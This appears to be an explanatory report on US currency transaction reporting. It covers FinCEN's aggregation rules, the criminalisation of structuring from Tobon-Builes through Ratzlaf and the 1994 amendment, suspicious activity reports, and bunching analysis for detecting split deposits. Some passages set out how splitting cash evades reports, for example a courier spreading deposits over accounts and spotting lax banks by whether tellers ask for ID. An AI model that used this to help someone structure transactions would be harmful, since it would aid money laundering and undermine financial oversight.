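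The bank totals cash in and cash out separately, and it neither adds the two totals together nor subtracts one from the other. A shop that deposits $7,000 and withdraws $6,000 in one day stays below the threshold, even though its transactions add up to $13,000. If it deposits $12,000 and withdraws $5,000, it is above the threshold, even though its balance rises by only $7,000.

The rule covers transactions "by or on behalf of" a person, so the bank adds up two kinds of totals, either of which can trigger a report. One is all the cash that a single conductor brings in, no matter who owns it. The other is all the cash that comes in for a single beneficiary, no matter who carries it.

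### A worked example

Suppose an incorporated restaurant has an account at a bank with several branches. One Tuesday, two employees handle its cash.

| Time | Branch | Conductor | Transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Main Street | Ruth | Deposits $4,500 |
| 1 p.m. | Main Street | Sam | Deposits $3,800 |
| 1 p.m. | Main Street | Sam | Withdraws $6,000 |
| 4 p.m. | Harbor | Ruth | Deposits $2,900 |

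No single transaction exceeds $10,000, so everything depends on the totals.

| Total for the day | Amount | Above $10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Cash in for the restaurant | $11,200 | Yes |
| Cash in by Ruth | $7,400 | No |
| Cash in by Sam | $3,800 | No |
| Cash out for the restaurant, by Sam | $6,000 | No |

The bank must file because of the first total. Without the deposit at the Harbor branch, the restaurant's cash in would have been $8,300 and no report would have been due. The rule does not allow the bank to subtract the withdrawal, which would also have brought the total below $10,000.

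Now suppose that Sam makes no deposit and Ruth puts $3,000 of her own cash into her personal account. The restaurant receives $7,400 and Ruth's account receives $3,000, so neither beneficiary crosses the threshold. But Ruth, as conductor, has deposited $10,400, and the bank must file if it knows that she made all three deposits. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) gives a similar example, in which a man deposits $5,000 into his own account and $6,000 into his employer's. The bank's report names both the man and his employer as beneficiaries, so the employer appears in FinCEN's database because its employee also deposited his own money.

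### What it means for a bank to know

FinCEN's *How should a financial institution complete a CTR* (1992), a ruling on how to fill in the form, defined knowledge, which the regulation for banks does not. Under the ruling, a bank is treated as knowing what any of its partners, directors, officers or employees knows, and whatever its existing systems, automated or manual, allow it to add up. So if the bank's computer totals the deposits to each account overnight, the bank cannot claim ignorance on the grounds that the teller at Main Street did not know what happened at Harbor.

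A bank may have to file a report even if it learns of the transactions only afterward. In one of the ruling's examples, an internal auditor reads the previous day's cash report and finds five deposits at three offices, totaling $25,000, to a department store's account. The store has an exemption for deposits of up to $17,000 a day, and each deposit is smaller than that, but the bank must still file once the auditor has seen the total. The casino rule, *Aggregation* in the Code of Federal Regulations, explicitly treats a casino as knowing what its employees learn at work, including what they learn from examining its books and logs.

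The word "existing" meant that the 1992 ruling did not require banks to build a system for adding up transactions, so a bank with poor records could have fewer reports to file than a bank with good ones, even if their customers did the same things. That was probably a fair allowance for small banks with paper ledgers. The allowance matters less today for deposits to a single account, which ordinary banking software can total, but it still matters a great deal for conductors, because software can't add up Ruth's deposits to different accounts unless a teller has recorded that she made them.

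### Companies with the same owner

When one person owns several businesses, the bank has to decide whether their cash transactions are on behalf of one person or several. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2001) dealt with the owner of three businesses that sold and serviced ATMs. Each business had its own tax number and bank account, and different employees made the withdrawals. But if one account ran short, money came from the others, and a single account paid the employees of all three. FinCEN concluded that the businesses did not operate separately and that the bank had to add up their cash as if it belonged to one person.

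In 2012, after banks asked about less obvious cases, FinCEN told them that they should generally presume separately incorporated companies are separate persons, even if they have the same owner. A bank can set this presumption aside if the facts contradict it, for example if the companies share employees and an address, if one company's account repeatedly pays another's expenses, or if the business accounts repeatedly pay the owner's personal bills. In FinCEN's example, two companies have the same owner and address and constantly mix their funds. If an employee of the first deposits $6,000 and an employee of the second deposits $5,000 on the same day, the bank files one CTR for $11,000 that names both companies.

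If the owner instead has a laundromat and a car wash with different staff, premises and books, the bank does not add the same two deposits together. It decides this from information it obtains in the ordinary course of business and does not have to search for connections. FinCEN repeated the presumption in 2018, saying that banks should treat such businesses as separate unless they have an "affirmative reason to believe otherwise" (quoted in *CTRs*, by the training firm Bankers Compliance).

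The presumption is sensible, since without it a bank would have to trace the ownership of every business customer. But it makes the result depend on how well the owner keeps the businesses separate. A family that runs three shops from one office and pays one shop's rent from another's account will generate reports that it would not if each shop had its own office and paid its own bills. The presumption also applies only when the bank totals cash by beneficiary. If one bookkeeper takes both the laundromat's $6,000 and the car wash's $5,000 to the bank, she has deposited $11,000 as conductor, even if the two companies are completely separate.

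### Sole proprietors, armored cars and ATMs

A sole proprietorship is not a legal person separate from its owner, so the 2012 presumption does not apply to it. If a plumber deposits $6,000 from his plumbing business and $5,000 from a weekend market stall, all $11,000 is his, but the bank may know the two businesses under different trade names. Some bankers told GAO that they had trouble adding up and reporting a sole proprietor's transactions under each name, and tracking transactions by location when a business had several.

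When an armored car delivers cash, the bank has to work out who the conductor is. Under a footnote to FinCEN's 2012 guidance, a driver acting as the bank's agent is not a party to the transaction, so the conductor is the person who gives the driver the cash. This exclusion does not apply if the shop hired the armored car. Read literally, the rule would then require the bank to add up all the cash that one driver delivered that day, even for unrelated shops. But GAO says only that banks must aggregate "certain" armored-car transactions, so the requirement seems to be narrower in practice.

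When cash is deposited through an ATM or a night deposit box, the bank knows the account but may not know who made the deposit. The cash still counts toward the account holder's total. On the 1992 form, banks could tick a box to show that they lacked this person's details because the cash had come by armored car, mail, night deposit or ATM. One example in FinCEN's 1992 ruling combined two night deposits with two deposits made with tellers at other branches. If the tellers remembered who had come in, the bank could look those people up in its records, and it had to report whatever it found.

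### Identifying people who are not customers

When a restaurant's deposits exceed $10,000, the bank already has the restaurant's details on file but may have none for the employee who brought the money. For a CTR, the bank must record specific identifying information, such as a driver's license number. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) prohibits recording only "known customer".

If the employee brings $12,400 in one deposit, the teller can ask for identification at the counter. With several smaller deposits, the bank may not learn that it needs identification until the person has left. In the worked example, Ruth is at the Harbor counter when the restaurant's total passes $10,000, but Sam had left Main Street three hours earlier.

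FinCEN said in 1992 that a bank did not have to identify people in advance for transactions below the threshold. It only had to make a reasonable effort afterwards to find the missing details, for example by searching its records or telephoning the store, and could tick a box if some were still missing. Today's form has an "aggregate transactions" checkbox for a similar purpose. GAO summarizes FinCEN's guidance as allowing a bank to use the box if it identified none of the people who conducted the transactions, every transaction was below the $10,000 threshold, and at least one took place with a teller.

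Even so, the banks GAO interviewed for its 2024 audit followed very different policies. One large bank collected information on the people conducting transactions of $500 or more because it believed the aggregation rules required this, and said much of the information proved unnecessary because no CTR followed. Another representative said many banks identify the person conducting every cash transaction as a best practice. Three large banks collected no such information below $10,000.

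These policies affect which reports the government receives. Suppose a man deposits $4,000 in cash into each of three friends' accounts at the same bank. If the bank identifies everyone who deposits $500 or more, it can see that one person deposited $12,000, and it files a CTR. If it identifies only people who deposit $10,000 or more, its records don't link the three deposits, and it files nothing unless a teller happens to recognize him.

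The three large banks seem to have read the rule correctly. The 1992 ruling accepted that banks do not gather identification for transactions too small to report, and the checkbox would make little sense if banks had to gather it. But a compliance officer cannot be certain that an examiner will agree, so it is safer to do more than the rule requires, as with exemptions.

Many institutions told GAO that aggregation had raised their costs for staff and software. FinCEN's estimate that a CTR takes eight minutes may miss much of this burden. America's Credit Unions' *Request for Comment Regarding Currency Transaction Report Filing* (2024), a letter from the credit unions' trade group, called the estimate reasonable for filling out the form, but said it did not necessarily include the time spent deciding whether a report was due. Aggregation probably accounts for a good part of that time, since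 it is easy to decide whether a single deposit above $10,000 must be reported. The following year, the group's president described aggregation as a persistent challenge in a letter to congressional committee leaders (CU Times, 2025).

### Counting only the beneficiary

Two of the banks GAO interviewed suggested adding up transactions by beneficiary and ignoring the conductor. The beneficiary is usually a customer, so the bank already has the name, address and tax number, and its software can calculate the total. Tellers would not have to ask someone depositing $600 for identification in case she came back later with $9,500.

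The reports might also become easier to use. Officials from some federal agencies, and from more than half of the state and local agencies GAO interviewed, said that large aggregated CTRs were hard to review and not necessarily useful. Officials from Customs and Border Protection and the Justice Department's organized crime and drug task forces said that these reports may combine unrelated transactions, which makes it hard to trace the money. One large bank had come across CTRs with more than 750 parties and split them by region to fit in all the details.

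If banks added up cash transactions only by beneficiary, they would not combine one conductor's deposits for unrelated customers in the same report, but some reports would still be long. If 200 employees deposit cash for a supermarket chain on the same day, the chain is one beneficiary with 200 conductors. The bank would still have to file a report on the chain and, unless FinCEN also changed the form, name every employee it had identified.

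On the other hand, the conductor may be the person an investigator wants to find. Consider a courier with $90,000 in drug money who deposits $9,000 into each of ten people's accounts at one bank. No beneficiary receives more than $10,000, so if the bank added up deposits only by beneficiary, it would not have to file a CTR. The Treasury introduced aggregation to catch this kind of splitting, and a courier who can no longer split cash within one account can easily spread it over several. The deposits would then be reported only if an employee noticed them and the bank filed a SAR.

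How much the government would lose depends on what banks do now. A bank that collects no information below $10,000 would probably miss the courier already, while a bank that starts collecting it at $500 would catch him. So the present rule works against couriers mainly at banks that do more than it requires, and a courier can tell which banks those are by whether the teller asks for identification.

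Knowing how many CTRs banks file only because of a conductor, and how often those reports help an investigation, would make it easier to choose between the two rules. FinCEN told GAO that it was asking stakeholders how useful each kind of aggregation is. Until it has an answer, dropping aggregation by conductor seems premature. But FinCEN could at least tell banks plainly that they need not identify anyone making a transaction below $10,000. A bank that knew the same conductor had made several deposits would still have to add them up, but no bank would feel obliged to question someone depositing $500.

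### Where FinCEN's review stands

In December 2024 GAO recommended that FinCEN simplify and clarify the aggregation requirements, and FinCEN agreed. In a June 2025 letter, FinCEN said it was working on this as part of two reviews under the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, one of the CTR's requirements and one of its dollar threshold. Both reviews were already overdue. Congress had specifically asked for possible improvements to aggregation for businesses with common ownership. GAO still lists its recommendation as open.

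FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told a House subcommittee in September 2025 that the bureau was "actively exploring" ways to streamline the reports, according to Orrick's *FinCEN director signals AML reporting reform and highlights priorities in congressional testimony* (2025). FinCEN has not yet proposed a rule on aggregation. In April 2026 it proposed changes to banks' anti-money-laundering programs, but these did not include CTR reform, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026). Leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) wrote in June that they were "deeply disappointed" that the proposal left the filing thresholds unchanged. The Treasury's regulatory plan for 2026 mentioned the two reviews, but its agenda listed no regulatory action on either, according to Debevoise's summary, *Treasury’s 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026).

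On September 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House committee that the department was working on higher thresholds based on how long a bank has known its customer. He gave no figures or timetable, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. Such thresholds could make it harder to add up transactions by conductor. Suppose an employee deposits $9,000 for a company that has banked there for thirty years and $9,000 for one that opened its account last month. If the two companies had different thresholds, FinCEN would have to decide which one applied to the employee's $18,000 total. If banks counted only by beneficiary, they could compare each company's deposits with its own threshold.

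## Making deliberate splitting a crime

Until January 1987, no federal law expressly prohibited a bank customer from splitting up cash to avoid a CTR. The 1970 Act allowed the Treasury to require reports from the bank and any other participant in a transaction, but the Treasury's regulation required them only from the bank. At oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Waldemar Ratzlaf and Loretta Ratzlaf v. United States* (1993), a government lawyer explained that the Treasury had not wanted to annoy customers by making them fill out the forms. As a result, when a customer spread cash over several days, neither the bank nor the customer had to report it.

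### How the courts disagreed

Prosecutors tried to fill the gap with two general criminal laws. One punished anyone who concealed a material fact from a federal agency by a "trick, scheme, or device". The other made a person who willfully caused someone else to do a prohibited act as guilty as if he had done it himself. They argued that a customer who tricked an innocent bank into not filing a report had concealed the transaction from the Treasury. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted this argument in 1987 in a case against a man who had divided each day's deposits among separate tellers or branches.

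The leading case for the government was *United States v. Tobon-Builes*. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the defendant bought about 21 cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each, $185,200 in all, under various names, some of them false. A jury convicted him of concealment, according to Judge Gibson's opinion for the Eleventh Circuit (1983). He appealed, arguing that he could not have concealed anything because he had no duty to report. The court upheld the conviction, reasoning that he knew about the reporting requirement and had purposely kept the banks from complying with it.

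Two years later the First Circuit (1985) reached the opposite result in *United States v. Anzalone*. On November 13, 1980, Anzalone had bought three $8,500 checks from the Haymarket Cooperative Bank. Between November 18 and December 1 he bought nine more, for $75,000 in total. The checks paid a stockbroker for bonds in the names of a public official's wife and mother. The bank filed no reports, and prosecutors did not charge it.

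The court threw out Anzalone's convictions because neither the Act nor the regulations had given him fair warning that he was doing anything illegal. It blamed the government for the confusion and cited the 1981 report in which GAO had told Congress that the regulations did not specifically prohibit dividing a large transaction into smaller ones. The court wrote that if the government wanted to impose a duty on customers, it should do so "in plain language".

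A concurring judge agreed about the later checks but had doubts about November 13, when Anzalone used two tellers at one branch and a third at another. The bank received $25,500 from him in one day, so in the judge's view it already had a duty to report, and Anzalone might have been hiding that duty from it. Spreading the other nine checks over two weeks had only kept a duty to report from arising.

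That distinction helps explain why even the Eleventh Circuit did not always side with the government. The court upheld Tobon-Builes's conviction, but three years later, in *United States of America v. Douglas A. Denemark* (Judge Tuttle, 1986), it rejected criminal liability for a man who had carried out 14 cash transactions at 14 different banks. He had used so many banks that probably none of them had anything to report.

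In June 1986 GAO told Congress that splitting could be illegal in one part of the country and legal in another. By then launderers were sending groups of people from bank to bank to make small transactions. Investigators called these people "smurfs", after the cartoon characters, according to *United States v. Morales-Vasquez*, a later appeals court decision.

### What Congress prohibited in 1986

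Congress responded in October 1986 with the Money Laundering Control Act, which added section 5324 to title 31 of the U.S. Code. It took effect three months later. The section prohibits three things when a person does them "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements:

- causing a financial institution not to file a required CTR, or trying to;
- causing it to file a CTR with a material omission or misstatement, or trying to;
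- structuring a transaction with one or more financial institutions, or helping or trying to do so.

The ban on structuring closed the gap because it applies whether or not a bank had a duty to report. A Senate committee gave the example of someone who turns $18,000 in cash into two $9,000 cashier's checks, at two banks or on two days, so that no bank will file a report. Neither transaction requires a CTR, but the customer has committed a crime. Whether the bank had to file is "wholly irrelevant" to the offense, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *U.S. v. Paul* (1994).

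The committee also said that someone who made the same two purchases for any other reason would not be guilty. Someone who split $2,000 into four transactions of $500 would not be guilty either, because no bank would have had to report the full amount.

In 1986, the maximum penalty for structuring was five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. In Anzalone's case, the First Circuit had quoted a basic maximum of one year and $1,000 for breaking the reporting law. The current statute, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, keeps the five-year maximum. It rises to ten years, with double the fine, if the person was also breaking another federal law or if the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months. In 1992, Congress extended the ban to cover cash crossing the border, and in 2001 to cover cash that non-financial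 businesses must report.

One person can also commit the offense several times. At the 1993 argument, the government's lawyer said he would count one violation each time the total passed $10,000, then restart the count from zero. Under that method, two checks for $9,500 each would be one offense, and four such checks would be two offenses.

### Ratzlaf's gambling debt

On October 20, 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf played blackjack at the High Sierra casino in Nevada and ended the evening owing the casino $160,000 in losses. The casino gave him a week to pay. He came back with $100,000 in cash in a shopping bag and said he did not want a written report of the payment. A casino official explained that the casino had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check for the full amount without reporting it. The casino then provided a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby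 banks.

The banks told Ratzlaf they also had to report cash transactions above $10,000. So he, his wife Loretta and the casino employee went from bank to bank around Lake Tahoe, buying checks for $9,500 each. At some banks the couple asked for two checks, one for each of them, and canceled the purchase when they heard the bank would have to file a report. They returned to the casino with $76,000 in checks. A few weeks later Ratzlaf gave three other people cash to buy more, and the couple bought another five themselves.

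Prosecutors never claimed that the cash came from crime, but they did say that Ratzlaf had something to hide from the IRS. The IRS was already auditing the couple because a computer had matched casinos' CTRs with the couple's tax returns, which showed no gambling income for 1986. But prosecutors charged him with structuring, not tax evasion.

The case depended on the meaning of "willfully". In 1988, section 5324 had no criminal penalty of its own. The penalty came from section 5322, which punished anyone "willfully violating" the reporting laws. The trial judge told the jury that, to convict, it had to find that Ratzlaf knew about the banks' duty to report and tried to defeat it, but not that he knew splitting was illegal. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him and sent him to prison. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction. Nine other circuits read the law the same way, and only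 the First Circuit disagreed.

In January 1994 the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, held that prosecutors had to prove that Ratzlaf knew his splitting was unlawful. Section 5324 already required a purpose of evading a report, so "willfully" would add nothing if it meant only that purpose. The government's lawyer had admitted this at oral argument. When lower courts applied the same penalty section to banks that failed to file CTRs and travelers who failed to declare cash, they had required a purpose to disobey the law. Ginsburg saw no reason to read the word differently for structuring.

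The government had argued that nobody splits cash innocently, so intending to evade the report was wrongful enough by itself. Ginsburg answered that structuring "is not inevitably nefarious". A small business owner might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week instead of a larger sum once a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Others might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse.

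Ginsburg also pointed out that the law often lets people split transactions to stay below a threshold. In 1873 the Court had said that someone who owed $20 could pay with two $10 checks to avoid a two-cent stamp tax on checks of $20 or more. Taxpayers in the 1990s could give someone $10,000 on December 31 and another $10,000 the next day without having to report a taxable gift. If any doubt remained about the meaning of "willfully", she wrote, the defendant should get the benefit of it.

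In his dissent, Justice Harry Blackmun argued that ignorance of the law is normally no defense and that "willfully" normally means only that a person acts deliberately. The word was still needed in section 5322, he argued, because that section also punished violations of other reporting rules that did not specify any purpose. The courts in the earlier cases had never had to separate knowledge of the reporting duty from knowledge of illegality, because a bank that knows it must file a report also knows that not filing is illegal. A customer, however, may know about the bank's duty without knowing about his own.

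Blackmun rejected Ginsburg's tax examples because tax law intentionally lets people arrange their affairs around its thresholds, while Congress had specifically prohibited doing so with cash reports. He also argued that a person who splits cash to avoid a report already knows that the government regulates large cash transactions, and so has some warning.

Ginsburg's reading fit the text better, since it is hard to see why Congress would punish only "willful" structuring if all structuring was willful. But Blackmun was probably right about what Congress wanted. The Senate committee had written that the new law would "codify" *Tobon-Builes*, in which it was enough that the defendant knew about the reports and meant to prevent them. Justice Department officials had also told the bill's Senate sponsor that the evidence in *Anzalone* and *Denemark* would have proved a willful violation, because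 both men had purposely avoided the reports.

### The law since September 1994

When the ruling came, agents in many pending cases had already finished investigating without looking for evidence that the defendant knew structuring was illegal, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, part of its manual for prosecutors. Many of those cases collapsed, and people who had already been convicted began filing petitions to overturn their convictions. The Fifth Circuit applied the ruling to Pipkin, who had taken part in a scam that cost a mortgage lender at least $14 million. The court reversed his structuring convictions because the evidence did not show that he knew structuring was illegal, but it upheld his convictions for wire fraud and money laundering.

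Blackmun's prediction that the ruling would make prosecution "difficult or impossible in most cases" may have been too pessimistic for new investigations. Ginsburg had noted that juries could infer knowledge from a defendant's behavior, and in 1995 the Ninth Circuit upheld structuring convictions by a jury that had received the stricter instruction. The collapse of the older cases shows only that agents had not gathered evidence of knowledge, which they had not been told they would need.

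On September 23, 1994, a little over eight months after the decision, Congress gave section 5324 its own criminal penalty and left out the word "willfully". The same law also ordered the Treasury to exempt more routine customers. As the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction* explains, prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant acted for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements.

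Prosecutors must prove that the defendant structured a transaction or tried to, knew that banks report large cash transactions, and meant to prevent a report. They don't have to prove that the money came from crime, that anyone owed tax on it, or that the defendant knew structuring was illegal.

The amendment took structuring out of section 5322 but kept the word "willfully" there for other violations, such as a bank's failure to file. Williams argues in *The Willful Standard in Bank Criminal Statutes* that the stricter reading in *Ratzlaf* still applies to other offenses that use the word. According to the Justice Department's manual, "willfully" in cases against banks arguably means only knowing about the reporting requirement. If Williams is right, prosecutors have to prove more against a bank that violates its reporting duty than against a customer who splits transactions to keep that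 duty from arising.

### Some hard cases

Suppose a shop owner takes in $18,000 of lawful cash in a week and deposits it in two parts on different days. She doesn't know that structuring is a crime. Under the *Ratzlaf* ruling, her ignorance of the law would have been enough to acquit her, whatever her reason for splitting the money. Today the result depends on that reason.

| Reason for making two deposits | Knows about the CTR? | Guilty today? |
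|---|---|---|
| Her insurance covers only $10,000 of cash in the shop | Yes | No |
| She wants to avoid the paperwork of a CTR | Yes | Yes |
| She fears that burglars will learn of the report | Yes | Yes |
| She deposits cash whenever the till is full | No | No |

The insured shop owner is innocent because she would make the same two trips if CTRs did not exist, even if she knows about the reports and is glad to avoid them. But her deposits may look exactly like structuring, so a copy of her insurance policy could help her show why she split them. Her case would be harder if she also admitted to a friend that she wanted to stay below $10,000, because Section 5324 refers to "the purpose" of evading a report and does not explain how to treat someone with two purposes.

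The guilt of an owner who splits deposits because she fears burglars depends on what exactly she fears. If she is afraid to keep $18,000 in the shop, she is in the same position as the insured owner. If she is afraid that someone at the bank will see the report and tell a burglar, she is trying to prevent the report, and her reason for doing so is irrelevant to guilt.

Wanting to avoid paperwork is no excuse either. At the 1993 oral argument, a justice asked about a small business owner who started making two trips to the bank a week instead of one so that the reporting requirement would not burden him. The government's lawyer replied that a business could ask its bank for an exemption. When pressed, the lawyer conceded that the owner would be guilty of a "technical violation" and that prosecutors could charge him, but said he hoped they would not.

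Businesses can't rely on exemptions, because the bank decides whether to grant them and many banks prefer to file reports. Ratzlaf's lawyer told the justices about a wholesale gun dealer who had made one cash deposit a week for years. When the bank stopped exempting him, he began depositing twice a week to protect his privacy, and prosecutors charged him with structuring. This was an advocate's account of another defendant's case, but it shows how a bank's reluctance to use exemptions can expose a lawful business to a criminal charge.

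A customer can easily learn about the CTR without learning that structuring is a crime. In *United States v. Ismail*, a bank employee explained to one of several brothers which deposits would require a CTR and which would not. She never told any of them that splitting deposits to avoid a CTR was illegal. Between January 1990 and October 1993, the brothers deposited $5.6 million in cash, checks and money orders, regularly in amounts between $9,000 and $10,000. Under present law, a jury that believed they had split deposits to avoid reports could convict them even if it believed they thought doing so was legal.

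### When the money is lawful

The case for punishing people who split lawful money rests on the fact that banks file CTRs before anyone knows which cash comes from crime. If splitting were illegal only for launderers, prosecutors would have to prove the laundering first, often without the reports that might have led them to it. Anyone who knew about the threshold could avoid a report by spreading transactions over several days.

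Splitting transactions does little harm, however, when the money is lawful. The government loses a record of a legal transaction, just as it does when someone keeps the cash at home or spends it. Five years in prison is a severe maximum for withholding such a record, and the government can also seize the money without convicting its owner. The law relies on prosecutors to leave harmless cases alone, and the government's lawyer told the justices that he could not promise they always would.

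The ban seems justified, because without it anyone who knew about the threshold could avoid a report by splitting their transactions. But Congress did not have to make every violation a felony. It could have reserved prison for people who were hiding another crime or who knew that structuring was illegal, and set a modest civil penalty for everyone else. The Treasury could also have required customers to sign the report themselves. Ratzlaf's lawyer accepted that Ratzlaf would have had no case if he had had a duty to file.

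Warning customers would have been simpler still. In 1988 the Treasury proposed that banks notify customers of the ban on structuring, but it withdrew the proposal the next year. Ratzlaf's lawyer said the Justice Department had requested the withdrawal, and noted that airports already displayed warnings about the border report. One justice doubted that anyone would read a poster in a bank, but a line on the deposit slip, or a sentence from the teller who explains the CTR, would reach many of the people who might break the law by accident. A few criminals might also learn of the threshold this way, but criminals are the customers most likely to know about it already.

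## Finding deposits split to stay under the threshold

Whether deposits count as structuring depends on the customer's purpose, which a bank usually has to infer from the deposits themselves. A bank must file a suspicious activity report if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that someone designed transactions totaling $5,000 or more to evade the Bank Secrecy Act. The threshold is $2,000 for most money services businesses. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring*, a ruling for banks and credit unions, gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on each of several days to avoid a currency transaction report.

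### From an alert to an investigation

Suppose a tile shop has deposited about $6,000 in cash every Friday for years, then makes five deposits of between $9,000 and $10,000 in two weeks. A teller may notice the change and refer it to the compliance department, or the bank's software may produce an alert. Some systems apply fixed rules to every account, while others compare a customer's activity with its own history and with similar businesses. The FFIEC manual warns that a filter for structuring is inadequate if it reacts only when a day's cash exceeds $10,000. The FFIEC examination procedures also say that a bank should not limit the number of alerts just to suit the staff it has.

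An analyst then compares the deposits with what the bank knows about the shop, such as what it sells and how its customers usually pay. The shop may have held a clearance sale or taken over a competitor. The manual points out that an inheritance or the sale of a house can also make an account look unusual, so an alert alone does not count as detecting suspicious activity. Once a review gives the bank reason to suspect something, it has 30 days to file a SAR, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect.

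A compliance officer or a committee makes the final decision on whether to file a report, which the manual calls "an inherently subjective judgment". The bank does not have to find out where the money came from or what crime is involved. If it files, it must not tell the customer. If the deposits continue, it reviews them again and can file another report within 120 days of the last one.

A bank that is in doubt has good reason to file a SAR, because federal law protects it from civil liability if the report is mistaken, while examiners may criticize it for a serious failure to report. *How strong are international standards in practice* (Nershi, 2025) reports that Swiss institutions file only after a thorough investigation, whereas American ones often file on a first impression.

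In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators tried to discourage unnecessary reports. They told banks that cash transactions near $10,000 do not require a SAR unless the bank has at least a reason to suspect evasion, according to NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025). They also said banks have no legal duty to document a decision not to file (JD Supra's *Suspicious Activity Reports*), although the examiners' manual had included an instruction to do so. The guidance does not change the law, according to the text on the Federal Reserve website. It may still matter in practice, because a bank that has to explain in writing every alert it dismisses may find it easier to file a report.

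SARs go into the same FinCEN database as CTRs. Some law enforcement officials told GAO that they opened investigations more often in response to a SAR than a CTR. But a SAR is only a lead, and prosecutors still need evidence of what the customer knew and intended, such as the bank employee's explanation of the CTR to one of the Ismail brothers.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a SAR started a case, because banks may not discuss whether they have filed one. After prosecutors charged Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, with structuring, the Lincoln Daily News reported in June 2015 that nobody knew whether his banks had filed one about him.

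### How to measure bunching

A bank or regulator can also look for structuring across all customers at once by checking for bunching, an excess of cases just below a threshold compared with what a smooth distribution would show. Economists have found bunching in many settings, such as among firms that report earnings just below the level at which a tax or a costly regulation begins (World Bank's *Ready, Set, Bunch!*). One can also look for it in merger prices just under a notification threshold.

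The method estimates how many deposits of each size there would be if nobody reacted to the threshold. The table shows invented figures for one bank's cash deposits over a year.

| Size of deposit | Expected | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7,001–$8,000 | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| $8,001–$9,000 | 850 | 850 | 0 |
| $9,001–$10,000 | 800 | 1,040 | +240 |
| $10,001–$11,000 | 750 | 600 | −150 |
| $11,001–$12,000 | 700 | 610 | −90 |
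| $12,001–$13,000 | 650 | 650 | 0 |
| $13,001–$14,000 | 600 | 600 | 0 |

The analyst sets aside the three bands closest to the threshold, where people may have changed their behavior. The counts in the other four bands lie on a straight line that falls by 50 deposits per band. Extending that line across the three excluded bands gives expected counts of 800, 750 and 700. Subtracting these from the observed counts leaves an excess of 240 deposits just below the threshold and a shortage of 240 just above it. One explanation is that 240 times a year somebody with about $11,000 deposited $9,500 and kept the rest or deposited it separately.

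The number of extra deposits just below the threshold need not equal the number missing above it. Someone who splits $18,500 into two equal deposits removes one from well above the threshold and adds two just below it. Real deposit counts rarely lie on a straight line, so researchers fit a curve and test whether chance could have produced the excess.

Round numbers cause more trouble with cash. People like to deposit exactly $10,000, which does not require a CTR and so falls in the band just below the threshold. That band would probably contain an excess of deposits even without the reporting rule. The analyst can check by looking for similar excesses at $8,000 or $12,000, where there is no threshold.

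Repeated deposits can also mislead. A shop that deposits $9,600 every week adds 52 deposits a year to the same band, but they reflect one owner's habits rather than 52 decisions. Marx (2018), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, showed that standard methods can give wrong estimates when people's choices in one period depend on those in the last, or when some people drop out of the data. In data on charities, the standard methods overestimated bunching. Following the same customers over time avoids these errors, and a bank could do this with its own records.

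### What researchers have found at money thresholds

There seems to be no published estimate of bunching at the $10,000 threshold itself. The government could not easily produce one from CTRs, because the calculation requires data on ordinary deposits below the threshold, which CTRs leave out. Banks have this data but seldom share it.

The clearest evidence comes from cryptocurrency. In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, recommended that exchanges screen customers who trade at least 1,000 dollars or euros. Some countries adopted that threshold, while others required exchanges to screen everyone. Nershi collected data on 150 million trades between cryptocurrencies and ordinary money on 66 exchanges in 12 countries over two months in 2020. Trades bunched below the threshold in countries where the law set one, but not in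 countries where exchanges had to screen every customer or in member countries that had not yet adopted the standards.

Nershi also compared exchanges in the British Virgin Islands with unregulated exchanges, before and after a screening threshold took effect in the islands. The shares of trades within $50 and within $10 below the threshold rose significantly on the British Virgin Islands exchanges but not on the unregulated ones. Trades did not bunch similarly at other thresholds in the data, so a preference for round numbers probably does not explain the result.

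This is good evidence that people respond to a threshold even when the rule is easy to obey, since screening is free and each customer goes through it only once. But the response to the $10,000 threshold could be weaker, because someone who deposits cash in his own account has already given the bank his name, whereas trading below a screening threshold may let him avoid identifying himself at all.

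In *Searching for Smurfs*, Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2023) looked for bunching at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. The bank uses confidential thresholds to decide which transactions to review, and the researchers wanted to know whether these had leaked to criminals. They examined about 50,000 transactions of one type and 250,000 of another, mostly from 2019. To protect the bank's system, they did not name the types, so the transactions may not have involved cash.

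They grouped the transactions by size, fitted a curve to the groups away from the threshold, and added the excess below the threshold to the shortage above it. In the invented example, this sum would be 480 deposits. They expressed the sum as a share of all transactions and recalculated that share on 10,000 random resamples to see how much it might vary by chance.

The researchers first tested the method on simulated transactions to find out how little splitting it could detect. When they split 0.5 percent of the transactions, it detected the splitting in both the smaller and the larger set, with estimates between 1.05 and 1.88 percent. When they split 0.1 percent, it missed the splitting in the smaller set and detected it in two of three tests on the larger one. At the bank's real thresholds, the highest estimate was 0.12 percent, which was not distinguishable from zero. So if criminals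 knew the confidential thresholds, too few used that knowledge for the method to detect it.

The Danish result suggests that a bank with a few hundred thousand transactions could detect quite a small amount of splitting at $10,000, if it can account for the round numbers. It doesn't show how customers behave at a threshold everybody knows.

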